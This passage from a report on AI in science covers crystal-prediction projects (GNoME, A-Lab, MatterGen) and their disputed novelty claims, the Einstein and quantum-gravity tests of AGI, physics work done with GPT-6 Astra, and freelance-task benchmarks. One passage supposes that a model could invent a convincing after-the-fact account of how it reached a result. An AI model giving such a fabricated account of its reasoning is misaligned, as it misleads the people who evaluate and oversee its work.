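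That isn't enough to make it stable, because the atoms might have even less energy in some other combination. Take two elements, A and B, that form two known compounds: A₂B, with a formation energy of −0.40 eV per atom, and AB₂, with −0.44. Someone proposes a crystal with the composition AB. The same atoms could instead form equal amounts of A₂B and AB₂, and the energy of that mixture would be

½ × (−0.40) + ½ × (−0.44) = −0.42 eV per atom.

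If the proposed crystal has a calculated energy of −0.45 eV, it lies 0.03 eV below the mixture, and the calculation predicts that it is stable. At −0.39 eV, it would lie 0.03 eV above the mixture and could release energy by splitting into the other two compounds.

The convex hull is formed by straight lines between the stable compounds on a graph of energy against composition. It marks the lowest energy that known compounds and their mixtures can reach at each composition. Finding a new crystal below the hull lowers the hull, which makes counts of stable crystals hard to interpret. Suppose a program finds two versions of a compound AB, with energies of −0.45 and −0.43. Both lie below the old hull, but only the lower-energy version is on the new one.

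*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google DeepMind's GNoME project had found 2.2 million crystals below the earlier hull, but only 381,000 of them were on the hull once it was recalculated to include the new crystals.

GNoME consists of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy much faster than DFT can calculate it. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. The networks picked out the promising ones, DFT checked them, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of picks that DFT confirmed rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent, compared with about 1 percent in an earlier search. By the end, the networks' typical error was 0.011 eV per atom, about a third of the margin in the AB example.

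Chemists' experiments had produced about 20,000 crystals that are stable according to density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and earlier programs had brought the total to 48,000. GNoME raised it to 421,000. No chemist could do this by hand, but GNoME's improvement was mostly over other software. These totals also depend on DFT, which makes mistakes. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 84 percent of the crystals with two or three elements still came out stable.

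Better evidence comes from 736 predicted crystals that match ones other scientists made independently. GNoME used databases from March 2021, and experimenters kept making new crystals after that. The 736 are only 0.2 percent of the 381,000, but hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the predictions were right.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with properties that users request, such as strong magnetism, instead of sorting through candidates. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) describe in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* how they trained it on about 608,000 crystals to reverse a process that gradually scrambles them. It starts from a random arrangement of atoms and produces a plausible crystal step by step. Its designers count a crystal as stable if it lies no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so a version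 of AB at −0.33 would pass in the earlier example. By that standard, 75 percent of a test sample was stable, but only 3 percent lay below the hull. Some tolerance is reasonable because crystals above the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does even though graphite has slightly less energy.

The lists have kept growing. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) covers 14.6 million structures, with 140 properties.

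### Making it

A prediction that a compound is stable doesn't include a way to make it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published the same day as the GNoME paper, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, designed to make predicted compounds as powders. Models trained on about 33,000 published procedures suggested the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the product with X-rays, which scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on its structure. If less than half of the product was the target compound, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

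The early recipes for one calcium iron phosphate produced intermediate compounds with almost as little energy as the target. This left only 0.008 eV per atom to drive the last step, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

In 17 days A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets, by the team's corrected count. In 11 of the 17 clear failures, the reactions were too slow. The researchers got two more compounds by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them further. They blamed another three failures on errors in the DFT energies. Nearly all the targets were on the hull or just above it, and within that range a lower energy didn't clearly improve the odds of success. Distance from the hull can rule out hopeless candidates, but it doesn't reliably predict which of the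 rest a laboratory can make.

People did part of the work. A program had narrowed the candidates to 146 that should be stable in air, and the researchers chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get. They also refilled supplies and dealt with hardware faults.

MatterGen relied more heavily on people. Zeni and colleagues asked it for crystals with four degrees of stiffness and generated 8,192 for each, or 32,768 in total. Automatic filters cut these to 75. Experts then chose four to make, and one attempt succeeded.

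### Showing that it is new

The A-Lab article, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 new compounds. According to Chemistry World, Robert Palgrave of University College London soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton joined him in a full review. Their review, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the compounds was new.

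The main reason was disorder. In many crystals, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random. A DFT calculation has to put a definite atom in every position, so programs replace the random crystal with an ordered one, in which each element has its own positions. Databases of known crystals often don't contain the ordered version, so it looks like a discovery.

Mg₃NiO₄ is an example. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered, the X-ray pattern would have extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion. The spacing of the atoms falls steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way between them, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of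 magnesium.

Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted ordering in two thirds of the compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. In half of them, the match between the calculated and measured X-ray patterns was too poor to prove anything, and three were already in the database. Five belonged to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Heat explains why disorder is so common. When two metals in equal amounts mix at random, the free energy falls by

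k × T × ln 2

for each position they share, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this comes to about 0.076 eV. In an oxide where half the atoms are oxygen it's still about 0.04 eV per atom, which is more than the margin by which AB beat its competitors. Standard DFT calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, where the term vanishes, so they can make an ordered crystal look stable that would never form in a furnace.

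About two years after publication, Nature printed an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. After rechecking the X-ray data by hand, they stood by 36 compounds, called four inconclusive and dropped one that had been in the training data. They still count a disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is fair for testing whether a robot can make a compound without having its recipe, but it can't support a claim of discovery. The original figure still appears in places, including a 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, which credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

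GNoME's much longer list has the same weakness. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, drew ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. With a sample this small, all ten would match about 6 percent of the time even if only three quarters of the list had such counterparts.

Their statistics on symmetry are stronger, because they cover all 384,870 entries in the database. Artificial ordering makes a crystal less symmetric. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which together account for about 34 percent of entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1 percent. Merchant and colleagues had counted 45,500 new structural patterns as a sign of variety, but some are probably old patterns with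 the atoms artificially sorted.

MatterGen's designers wrote a program to match ordered crystals with disordered ones that chemists had already reported, but it missed the one crystal they made, a tantalum chromium oxide. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that this crystal has the same structure as a compound that chemists first described in 1971. MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of the older compound, and the list that Microsoft used to check for novelty contained the disordered one.

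Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, with one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. But the two metals can mix in a wide range of proportions, so there are endless such compositions, and most would be uninteresting. Juelsholt had not contacted Zeni and colleagues before publishing. In their paper, they had described the product as a disordered version of the predicted material, but not as a known material.

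Some much smaller searches have succeeded. Helix (2026) reports that in 2025 a collaboration led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used machine learning to search for oxides with three elements and made two new crystals.

### Finding a use for it

Cheetham and Seshadri point out that chemists usually call a compound a material only when it has shown some use. More than a tenth of the compounds on GNoME's list contain highly radioactive elements. One of these, actinium, appears in thousands of entries, although a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Merchant and colleagues also filtered the list for lithium conductors for batteries and found 528 that looked promising, but only on the basis of calculations. A-Lab's run tested whether it could make compounds, not whether they were useful.

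Zeni and colleagues measured the crystal's bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, for which they had set a target of 200 gigapascals (GPa). Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, 21 percent below the target. The team preferred the highest, 169 GPa, because the powder sample probably wasn't fully compact, and so reported a value within 20 percent of the target. Both figures are lower than the 181 GPa that Juelsholt cites for the compound from 1971, so the crystal would not have been an improvement even if it had been new.

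Robotic laboratories have done better when they work on a known kind of material and aim for a property they can measure. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a robot, SPINBOT, that adjusted ten settings in making perovskite solar cells and produced cells with efficiencies above 23 percent. A university notice, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026), announced a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes for making industrial chemicals. Whether a compound is new hardly matters in projects like these, because researchers can measure whether the solar cell or catalyst performs better.

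The useful form of a material is not always the most stable one. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) used MatterGen to search for combinations of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. The form of hafnium oxide that interests chip designers is ferroelectric, meaning that it keeps an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. This form typically has about 0.05 eV per atom more energy than the most stable one, so a search limited to the most stable structures would miss it.

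As far as is publicly known, no new crystal from GNoME, A-Lab or MatterGen has yet reached commercial use. This is a weak criticism so far, because a new material often takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to a product.

### Whom the AI has to outdo

Each meaning of discovery brings in a different comparison group.

| Meaning | Evidence | What the AI has to outdo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
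| Predicted stable | GNoME's 381,000 crystals | Earlier search programs | AI far ahead |
| Made | 36 of A-Lab's 57 targets | A skilled chemist with the same targets, equipment and time | Nobody has run the comparison |
| Confirmed new | Two oxides from the Nanyang collaboration; none from A-Lab | Specialists who know the older literature | People ahead |
| Useful | Solar cells, catalysts | The best material already on the market | No known commercial win for a new crystal |

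The missing comparison with human chemists on synthesis would be fairly cheap to run. Someone could give a few experienced chemists A-Lab's 57 targets, its furnaces and 17 days. A-Lab would probably make more attempts, since it ran about 21 a day around the clock. But only 30 percent of its recipes worked, and a chemist might need fewer attempts. Regrinding the powder and heating it again, which rescued two failed targets, is standard practice for a chemist but wasn't in A-Lab's repertoire.

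Requiring a new material to be useful raises the standard most. A new battery material has to compete with those that companies already sell, which thousands of engineers have spent decades improving. An AI that designed a better one would have outperformed something like the large organisations of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, though only at one task. Researchers can announce two million stable crystals without showing that any of them is better than a material already on sale.

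Even complete success by GNoME and MatterGen would be little evidence of broad ability, because they handle inorganic crystals and leave out other materials such as polymers, glasses and composites. At their best, they would be narrow superhuman systems like AlphaFold.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

Independent checks of the shortened Riemann proof took about a day. For a material, the final check is an experiment. Each of A-Lab's attempts needed hours in a furnace. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would take about 310 years to try to make all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals.

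Experiments also give less definite answers than Lean does. Two different structures can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, so a good match doesn't prove that a sample has the intended structure. Zeni and colleagues concluded from their measurements that tantalum made up a third of the metal atoms in their crystal. Juelsholt analysed the same data and got 43 percent, and traces the difference to a setting in the original analysis that treats the atoms as completely still, which is physically impossible.

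GNoME improved so quickly because DFT gave it a fast automatic check for each guess. No equally fast check exists for whether a laboratory can make a crystal, or whether the crystal is new or will be useful. This fits the suspicion that AI pulls ahead first where a computer can check the answers. But an AI that relies on such a check can also inherit its errors. GNoME inherited DFT's failure to account for disorder and repeated the error across a very long list of predictions.

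Genewein and colleagues list slow experiments as a possible obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, which they call the "Embodied Bottleneck". Their argument starts from the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can't get far beyond human concepts. To get further, it would have to form new concepts from raw data and test them against the physical world. It might think of a new law in seconds, but the speed of the test would still depend on how fast chemicals react and equipment can move. The same limit would apply to an AI that tried to improve its own hardware. They don't know whether this would halt progress or only slow it.

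AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. A-Lab recorded which pairs of compounds had reacted and what they formed, then skipped recipes that would lead to the same intermediates. For some targets, this cut the number of recipes worth trying by up to 80 percent. A-Lab has since added an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. If every target needed one recipe instead of the six or so that A-Lab averaged, the 310 years would shrink to about 50, and a hundred laboratories could finish in six months.

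Adding laboratories doesn't shorten a single long experiment, such as a test of whether a battery still works after ten years of daily use. Engineers often speed up ageing with heat, but then they need evidence that heat does the same damage as time, and some of that evidence has to come from batteries that have aged at the normal rate.

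## Physics tests: deriving relativity and quantizing gravity

Every problem in OpenAI's October release, like the Riemann hypothesis, had an exact statement before the AI began. Two tests from physics instead require a new theory. The test from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is for an AI to derive general relativity from what physicists knew in 1911. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the physicist David Deutsch agreed on a test in which an AI works out quantum gravity and explains how it did so. Both are tests of AGI, although hardly any human has done anything comparable. In autumn 2026, two physicists used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on problems of this kind, including quantum gravity.

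### The Einstein test

Hassabis described his test in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, according to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he still held to the test in October.

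General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Many of the ideas it needed existed in 1911, but nobody had put them together. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Hermann Minkowski had merged space and time into one geometry, and two Italian mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces.

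An examiner could check the AI's theory against numbers. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and by 1911 astronomers had long known that it does so about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In general relativity the extra rotation per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits per century make 43.

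That match alone would prove little. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Newton's theory gives the right answer for Mercury if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check. Einstein predicted 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, and an AI could copy that number from the literature of the time, but it could not copy the finished theory's value of 1.75.

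Hall's exponent also illustrates an argument in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants that language models have mastered induction, or finding patterns in data, and are quickly getting better at deduction. But he thinks they lack a mechanism for abduction, or inventing a new hypothesis to explain the facts. When data are scarce, as they were for general relativity, many hypotheses compress them equally well, which is a problem for the rival view that creativity is a form of data compression. Hall fit Mercury's orbit by adjusting only one number, but this didn't explain why the orbit was that way.

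Scientists in this position have often relied on convictions that the data didn't support. Ian Leslie, writing about Zahavy's argument, cites Michael Faraday, who expected apparently separate forces to be unified because he believed God had made an orderly world. It isn't obvious that a machine needs such beliefs. The October proofs that applied a tool from one field of mathematics to a distant one look somewhat like jumps, and they appeared nine months after Zahavy's article. But they connected existing ideas to an existing question, and a proof checker could confirm the connection at once.

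### Keeping 1915 out of the training data

Current models were trained on thousands of accounts of general relativity, so a fair test needs a new model trained only on texts that predate the theory. Later knowledge can still get into the training data, since a library may list a 1920 reprint under its original date, or a scanned book may include a modern preface. A cutoff that is off by even two years would reveal much of the answer, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of the theory in 1913 that had most of the final framework, though with the wrong equations.

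The examiners know the answer too. If they ask for a theory in which matter curves spacetime, they have supplied the main idea, and even if they only ask how to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have chosen the problem. They could also run the model a thousand times and pick the attempt closest to Einstein's, which a physicist in 1911 could not have done. To prevent this, they would have to let the model choose its best theory and grade only that one.

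Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a model for historical research, Ranke-4B, on about 80 billion tokens of text from 1913 or earlier. Its cutoff is slightly too late for this test. The size of its dataset also reflects how little old text there is, since leading models train on more than a hundred times as much. A model trained on so little text would probably reason poorly about anything, so its failure to derive general relativity would be almost no evidence of what AI can or can't do in principle. As far as is publicly known, no model with a 1911 cutoff has derived the theory.

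A cheaper approach is to keep a modern model and disguise the question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. This makes recitation harder, but a model may still recognise a famous idea under another name, and it doesn't have to formulate the problem itself. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs, not only relativity. Testing a series of discoveries would give a success rate, and the more obscure ones would be less likely to leak into the training data.

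### Altman and Deutsch on quantum gravity

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, has long argued that intelligence means creating new explanations and that chatbots don't do this. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. Deutsch said that this would convince him, and Altman accepted it as the test.

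Nobody knows the right theory of quantum gravity, so it can't leak into the training data. But that also means there is no known answer to grade against, so physicists would have to agree on whether the AI had succeeded.

The AI's account of its work is meant to show that it understood what it was doing and chose the problem for a reason. A language model could make up a convincing account afterwards, as people sometimes do. Logs of everything the model wrote while it worked would be better evidence, and developers can store these, though historians have no such record of Einstein's thinking.

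### Posing a problem and surpassing everyone

Hassabis wants AGI to have all human cognitive abilities ("And I mean all"), according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. He is therefore comparing AGI with humanity at its best, including Einstein. He also says that to help humanity achieve new breakthroughs, AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not only solve an equation or a conjecture. By this reasoning, even a very difficult proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not demonstrate the required ability, because a human made the conjecture.

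Deutsch arrives at a similar test from a different premise. He thinks that everyone can create explanations, and that Einstein did the same kind of thing as other people. Solving quantum gravity is therefore not necessary for AGI, and nearly every human would fail to do it. It is meant to be sufficient, because the problem is so hard that a machine unable to create explanations would be very unlikely to solve it by accident or imitation.

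Musk said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show superintelligence, and his criterion is only whether the AI has gone beyond human ability. If he applied it consistently, quantizing gravity would also be a test of superintelligence, because no human has done it. The Einstein test would not be, because a human passed it in about eight years. The same feat can therefore be evidence of AGI to someone who looks at the kind of thinking involved, and of superintelligence to someone who looks at whether the AI has outdone humans.

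Genewein and colleagues, at Hassabis's own company, define AGI by the median human, who could not derive general relativity from the physics of 1911. Neither could the median physicist. A system could therefore be AGI by their definition and fail Hassabis's test. A system that was brilliant at theoretical physics but hopeless at managing a budget could also pass the test without being AGI by his definition or theirs. Hassabis presumably thinks such a system unlikely, but many people thought the same about a machine that could prove hard theorems and do little else.

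The history of general relativity shows how much it can matter who poses the problem. In the summer of 1915 Einstein lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen, where the mathematician David Hilbert took an interest in it. By late November, when Einstein reached the final equations, Hilbert had come close to them too. Hilbert needed about five months for a problem that Einstein had taken years to formulate. The AI systems of 2026 have mostly worked, as Hilbert did, on problems that someone else formulated. A machine that could match what Hilbert did would still be formidable.

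Sometimes, though, answering a question is harder than posing it. Riemann stated his hypothesis in a few lines, and the proof took 167 years. But questions are much harder to score than proofs. A computer can check a proof in a day, while the value of a question may not become clear for decades, so developers have no quick signal for training a model to ask good ones.

Ordinary people often come up with modest new questions, such as why a machine at work jams only on Mondays. If the ability to pose problems is a mark of general intelligence, examiners could test whether an AI can come up with questions like these. Asking it to come up with Einstein's question also tests for extraordinary depth, so if it failed, examiners couldn't tell whether it lacked that depth or the ability to pose problems at all.

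### Chandrasekaran's quantization of gravity

Physicists often quantize gravity by treating it as small ripples on a fixed spacetime. Their calculations then produce infinities that they can't remove without introducing ever more unknown constants. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) instead assumes no fixed spacetime. He is a physicist at Stanford and, VentureBeat reports, a researcher at OpenAI.

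Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region a signal can cross on its way from one event to a later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary and meet at a surface called the corner. Einstein's equations constrain the data one may choose on this boundary. He solves these constraints first and then quantizes what is left, mainly the gravitational waves crossing the cones and the geometry of the corner.

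The next step is a clock that measures how far light rays travel, in a suitable unit, from near the earlier event to the corner. Gravitational waves slow the spreading of the rays, so the rays must travel further to reach a corner of the same size. In simplified form,

clock reading = radius of the corner × e^Ξ

where Ξ measures the focusing by the waves and can't be negative. Suppose the reading may not exceed 10. Without waves, the radius can be as large as 10. If Ξ is 0.69, then e^Ξ is about 2, so the radius can be at most 5 and the area at most a quarter as large. A limit on the clock therefore limits both the area and the waves. Chandrasekaran argues that only a finite number of independent quantum states can satisfy it.

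From this he derives the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy is proportional to its area, and a small correction that Ashoke Sen had found by another method. He also derives Einstein's equations with their first quantum correction at low energies.

Chandrasekaran also finds that certain quantities stay finite although the usual expansion makes them infinite. A toy formula, 1/(1 + G × N), shows how this can happen. G is the strength of gravity and N is the number of short wavelengths included. With G = 0.01 and N = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 0.0001. Expanding it in powers of G gives 1 − 10,000 + 100,000,000 and so on, and each correction grows without limit as N increases.

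Chandrasekaran is the sole author. He credits Astra with contributing to "several of the calculations and proofs" over many months of back-and-forth work. This used about 400 million tokens, roughly 1/300 of the number OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Altman shared the paper, which drew headlines about a theory of everything. It covers only empty spacetime, with no matter in it. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, answered his title question with "Not yet." Oppenheim, who is developing a competing theory, thinks the classical part looks sound. His main objections concern the quantum part:

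- Solving the restrictions before quantizing can be done in different ways, which will almost certainly lead to different quantum theories.
- Chandrasekaran assumes diffeomorphism invariance, the central symmetry of general relativity, without showing that a theory with all the assumed properties exists.
- He calculates the entropy without counting a black hole's microscopic states, and his argument that there are finitely many states assumes something equivalent.
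- The derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an energy operator that he never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents compare the work with 21 known obstacles. They judged that it solves one, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. He didn't check every detail of their assessment, so his own objections deserve more weight.

Three days later Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examined the clock mathematically. The uncertainty principle prevents certain pairs of quantities from both being small. The waves on short stretches of a light ray include such pairs, and their unavoidable fluctuations grow as the stretches get shorter. In a simplified version of the theory, the least possible focusing grows with the square of the resolution, so resolving the ray ten times more finely raises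 this minimum about a hundredfold. Since the focusing is in the exponent, the lowest clock reading eventually exceeds any limit, and no states remain. Subtracting these fluctuations avoids the problem, but Ξ can then be negative, and the argument for a maximum area no longer works.

Mogni also found that one step in the finiteness proof gives a finite result only if the number of states is already finite, which is close to Oppenheim's complaint about circularity. None of this refutes the theory, because Mogni leaves open whether the full version escapes the problem, but the entropy result depends on the disputed step. Chandrasekaran writes that a fully rigorous proof about the clock is still needed. He also hasn't calculated how two gravitons scatter off each other, which he calls an important test.

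### Craig's Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the forces as small corrections, but this fails for something as basic as the proton's mass, as Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) explains. They can avoid the approximation by replacing spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points. This works for the strong force, but for fifty years nobody could do it for the whole model. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) offers a candidate lattice definition of the whole model. Nathaniel Craig is a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI.

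The weak force is difficult to put on a lattice because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest equation for a massless particle of momentum p contains sin(ap)/a. This is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = π/a, which produces an unwanted second particle. In four dimensions this gives 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one. In the 1990s physicists found a method, overlap fermions, that removes the extra particles and still separates left from right. But it leaves an angle, or phase, undetermined for every configuration of the force fields. Someone has to choose these phases so that they vary smoothly, respect the symmetries of the forces, and remain consistent around every closed loop of changes to the fields.

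Martin Lüscher did this for forces like electromagnetism by shrinking the field to zero and tracking the phase. The weak and strong forces are harder because their field strength has two parts that shrink at different rates. For example, parts of 10 and −10 cancel, but halving the underlying potential changes them to 5 and −2.5, so the field strength rises from 0 to 2.5. A rise like this can take the field outside the range where the method works.

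Craig compares the lattice with finer and finer copies of itself instead. Let Ω₀ be the amount by which the phase twists around a tiny loop on the original lattice, and Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on the twists on the finer ones. Each comparison supplies one difference, and

(Ω₀ − Ω₁) + (Ω₁ − Ω₂) + (Ω₂ − Ω₃) + … = Ω₀

because the intermediate terms cancel and the twist falls to zero on very fine lattices. Adding up the comparisons therefore gives a rule with the right phases for small loops. Large loops need a separate proof. Craig carries this out for a bigger symmetry group that contains the Standard Model's, and then restricts the result.

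Craig had this strategy before he involved Astra but couldn't prove that it worked in every case he needed. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, which Craig describes in a guest post for OpenAI, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. VentureBeat quotes him as calling the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The lattice theory remains a candidate because no one has settled whether it satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that keeps its probabilities from becoming negative, or whether it turns into the familiar Standard Model as the spacing shrinks to zero.

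### From a consistent theory to a confirmed one

A theory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the world, so checking the mathematics in Lean can't decide between two consistent theories. In 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity but predicted that the Sun does not bend starlight. Einstein's general relativity predicted a bending of 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers measured results near that value during the eclipse of 1919.

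Quantum gravity has no test comparable to the eclipse observations that supported general relativity. Its effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times those of the largest particle collider. Chandrasekaran and Sen get the same correction to a black hole's entropy. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, that correction is in the hundreds, compared with a total entropy of about 10^77. Their agreement is a useful check of one calculation against another, but nobody can measure a difference that small. Chandrasekaran also points out that two quantum theories with the same low-energy limit could predict different probabilities for the same measurement, so recovering Einstein's equations wouldn't show which theory is right.

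Craig's case is easier, because experiments have already confirmed the Standard Model over a very wide range of energies. He needs to show that his lattice version is the same theory, which is largely a mathematical question, like the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory.

Neither result passes either test as worded. The Einstein test doesn't apply because Astra's training data include the physics of the past century. Chandrasekaran's work comes closer to the test that Altman and Deutsch agreed on, but physicists don't accept that it has solved quantum gravity, and the stated reasons for choosing the problem and the approach are his. Craig's problem is not quantum gravity, and people had posed it decades earlier. His result is still good evidence of Astra's skill at proof, because by his own account a leading specialist had a plan and couldn't complete it alone.

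Chandrasekaran's acknowledgement doesn't specify which ideas came from Astra. OpenAI could clarify this, at least in part, by publishing the 400 million tokens of the exchange between the two.

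## Freelance projects and everyday research tasks

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that helped Chandrasekaran and Craig with their calculations and proofs, produces acceptable work on only about one in five freelance projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 does so on about two in five. A varied set of ordinary jobs is a better test of breadth than a hard proof, which is evidence of depth in one field.

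### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

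An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people each judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They don't use a checklist, because in early trials some work met every item on a list and still fell short of professional standards. The majority decides whether a project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

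The judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each project and agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Agreement was probably easy because almost all the work they saw was bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI agents produce more complex work, so the recent scores may be less certain than the early ones.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. They were worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total, so Manus succeeded mostly at cheap projects. Across all the agents, 46 percent of submissions were poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete, 18 percent had corrupt or unusable files, and 15 percent were inconsistent across files. Some had several of these faults. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. A house looked different from one 3D view to the next, and floor plans didn't match the sketches in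 the brief.

Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking, listening or trying out a game. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

By November 2026 the score had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic published this score alongside scores for other recent models, some of which are in this table.

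| Test (percent) | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 41.3 |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 56.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 |
| Reading charts | 44.8 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| Controlling simulated robots | 27.6 | 29.8 | 39.4 | 64.9 |

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent means it passed about 99 of the 240 projects. It is hard to say how close that is to human level. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork and completed 89 earlier jobs, so the AI has to match an experienced specialist each time. Few people could do that in more than a handful of the 23 fields, since someone who animates characters for a living usually can't design machine parts. Fable 5.2 may therefore already pass more of these projects than any one person would.

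The scoring sets human level at 100 percent because the professional's own work defines success. But a second freelancer in the same trade would sometimes do worse than the first. Giving the projects to other freelancers would be a simple way to measure a competent human's score, which might be well below 100 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues left work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring and project management, out of their benchmark, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI could do those jobs.

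### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures AI on the company's own work. In March, agents working without human intervention completed 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

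The type of task made an even bigger difference. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a new model's training run for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

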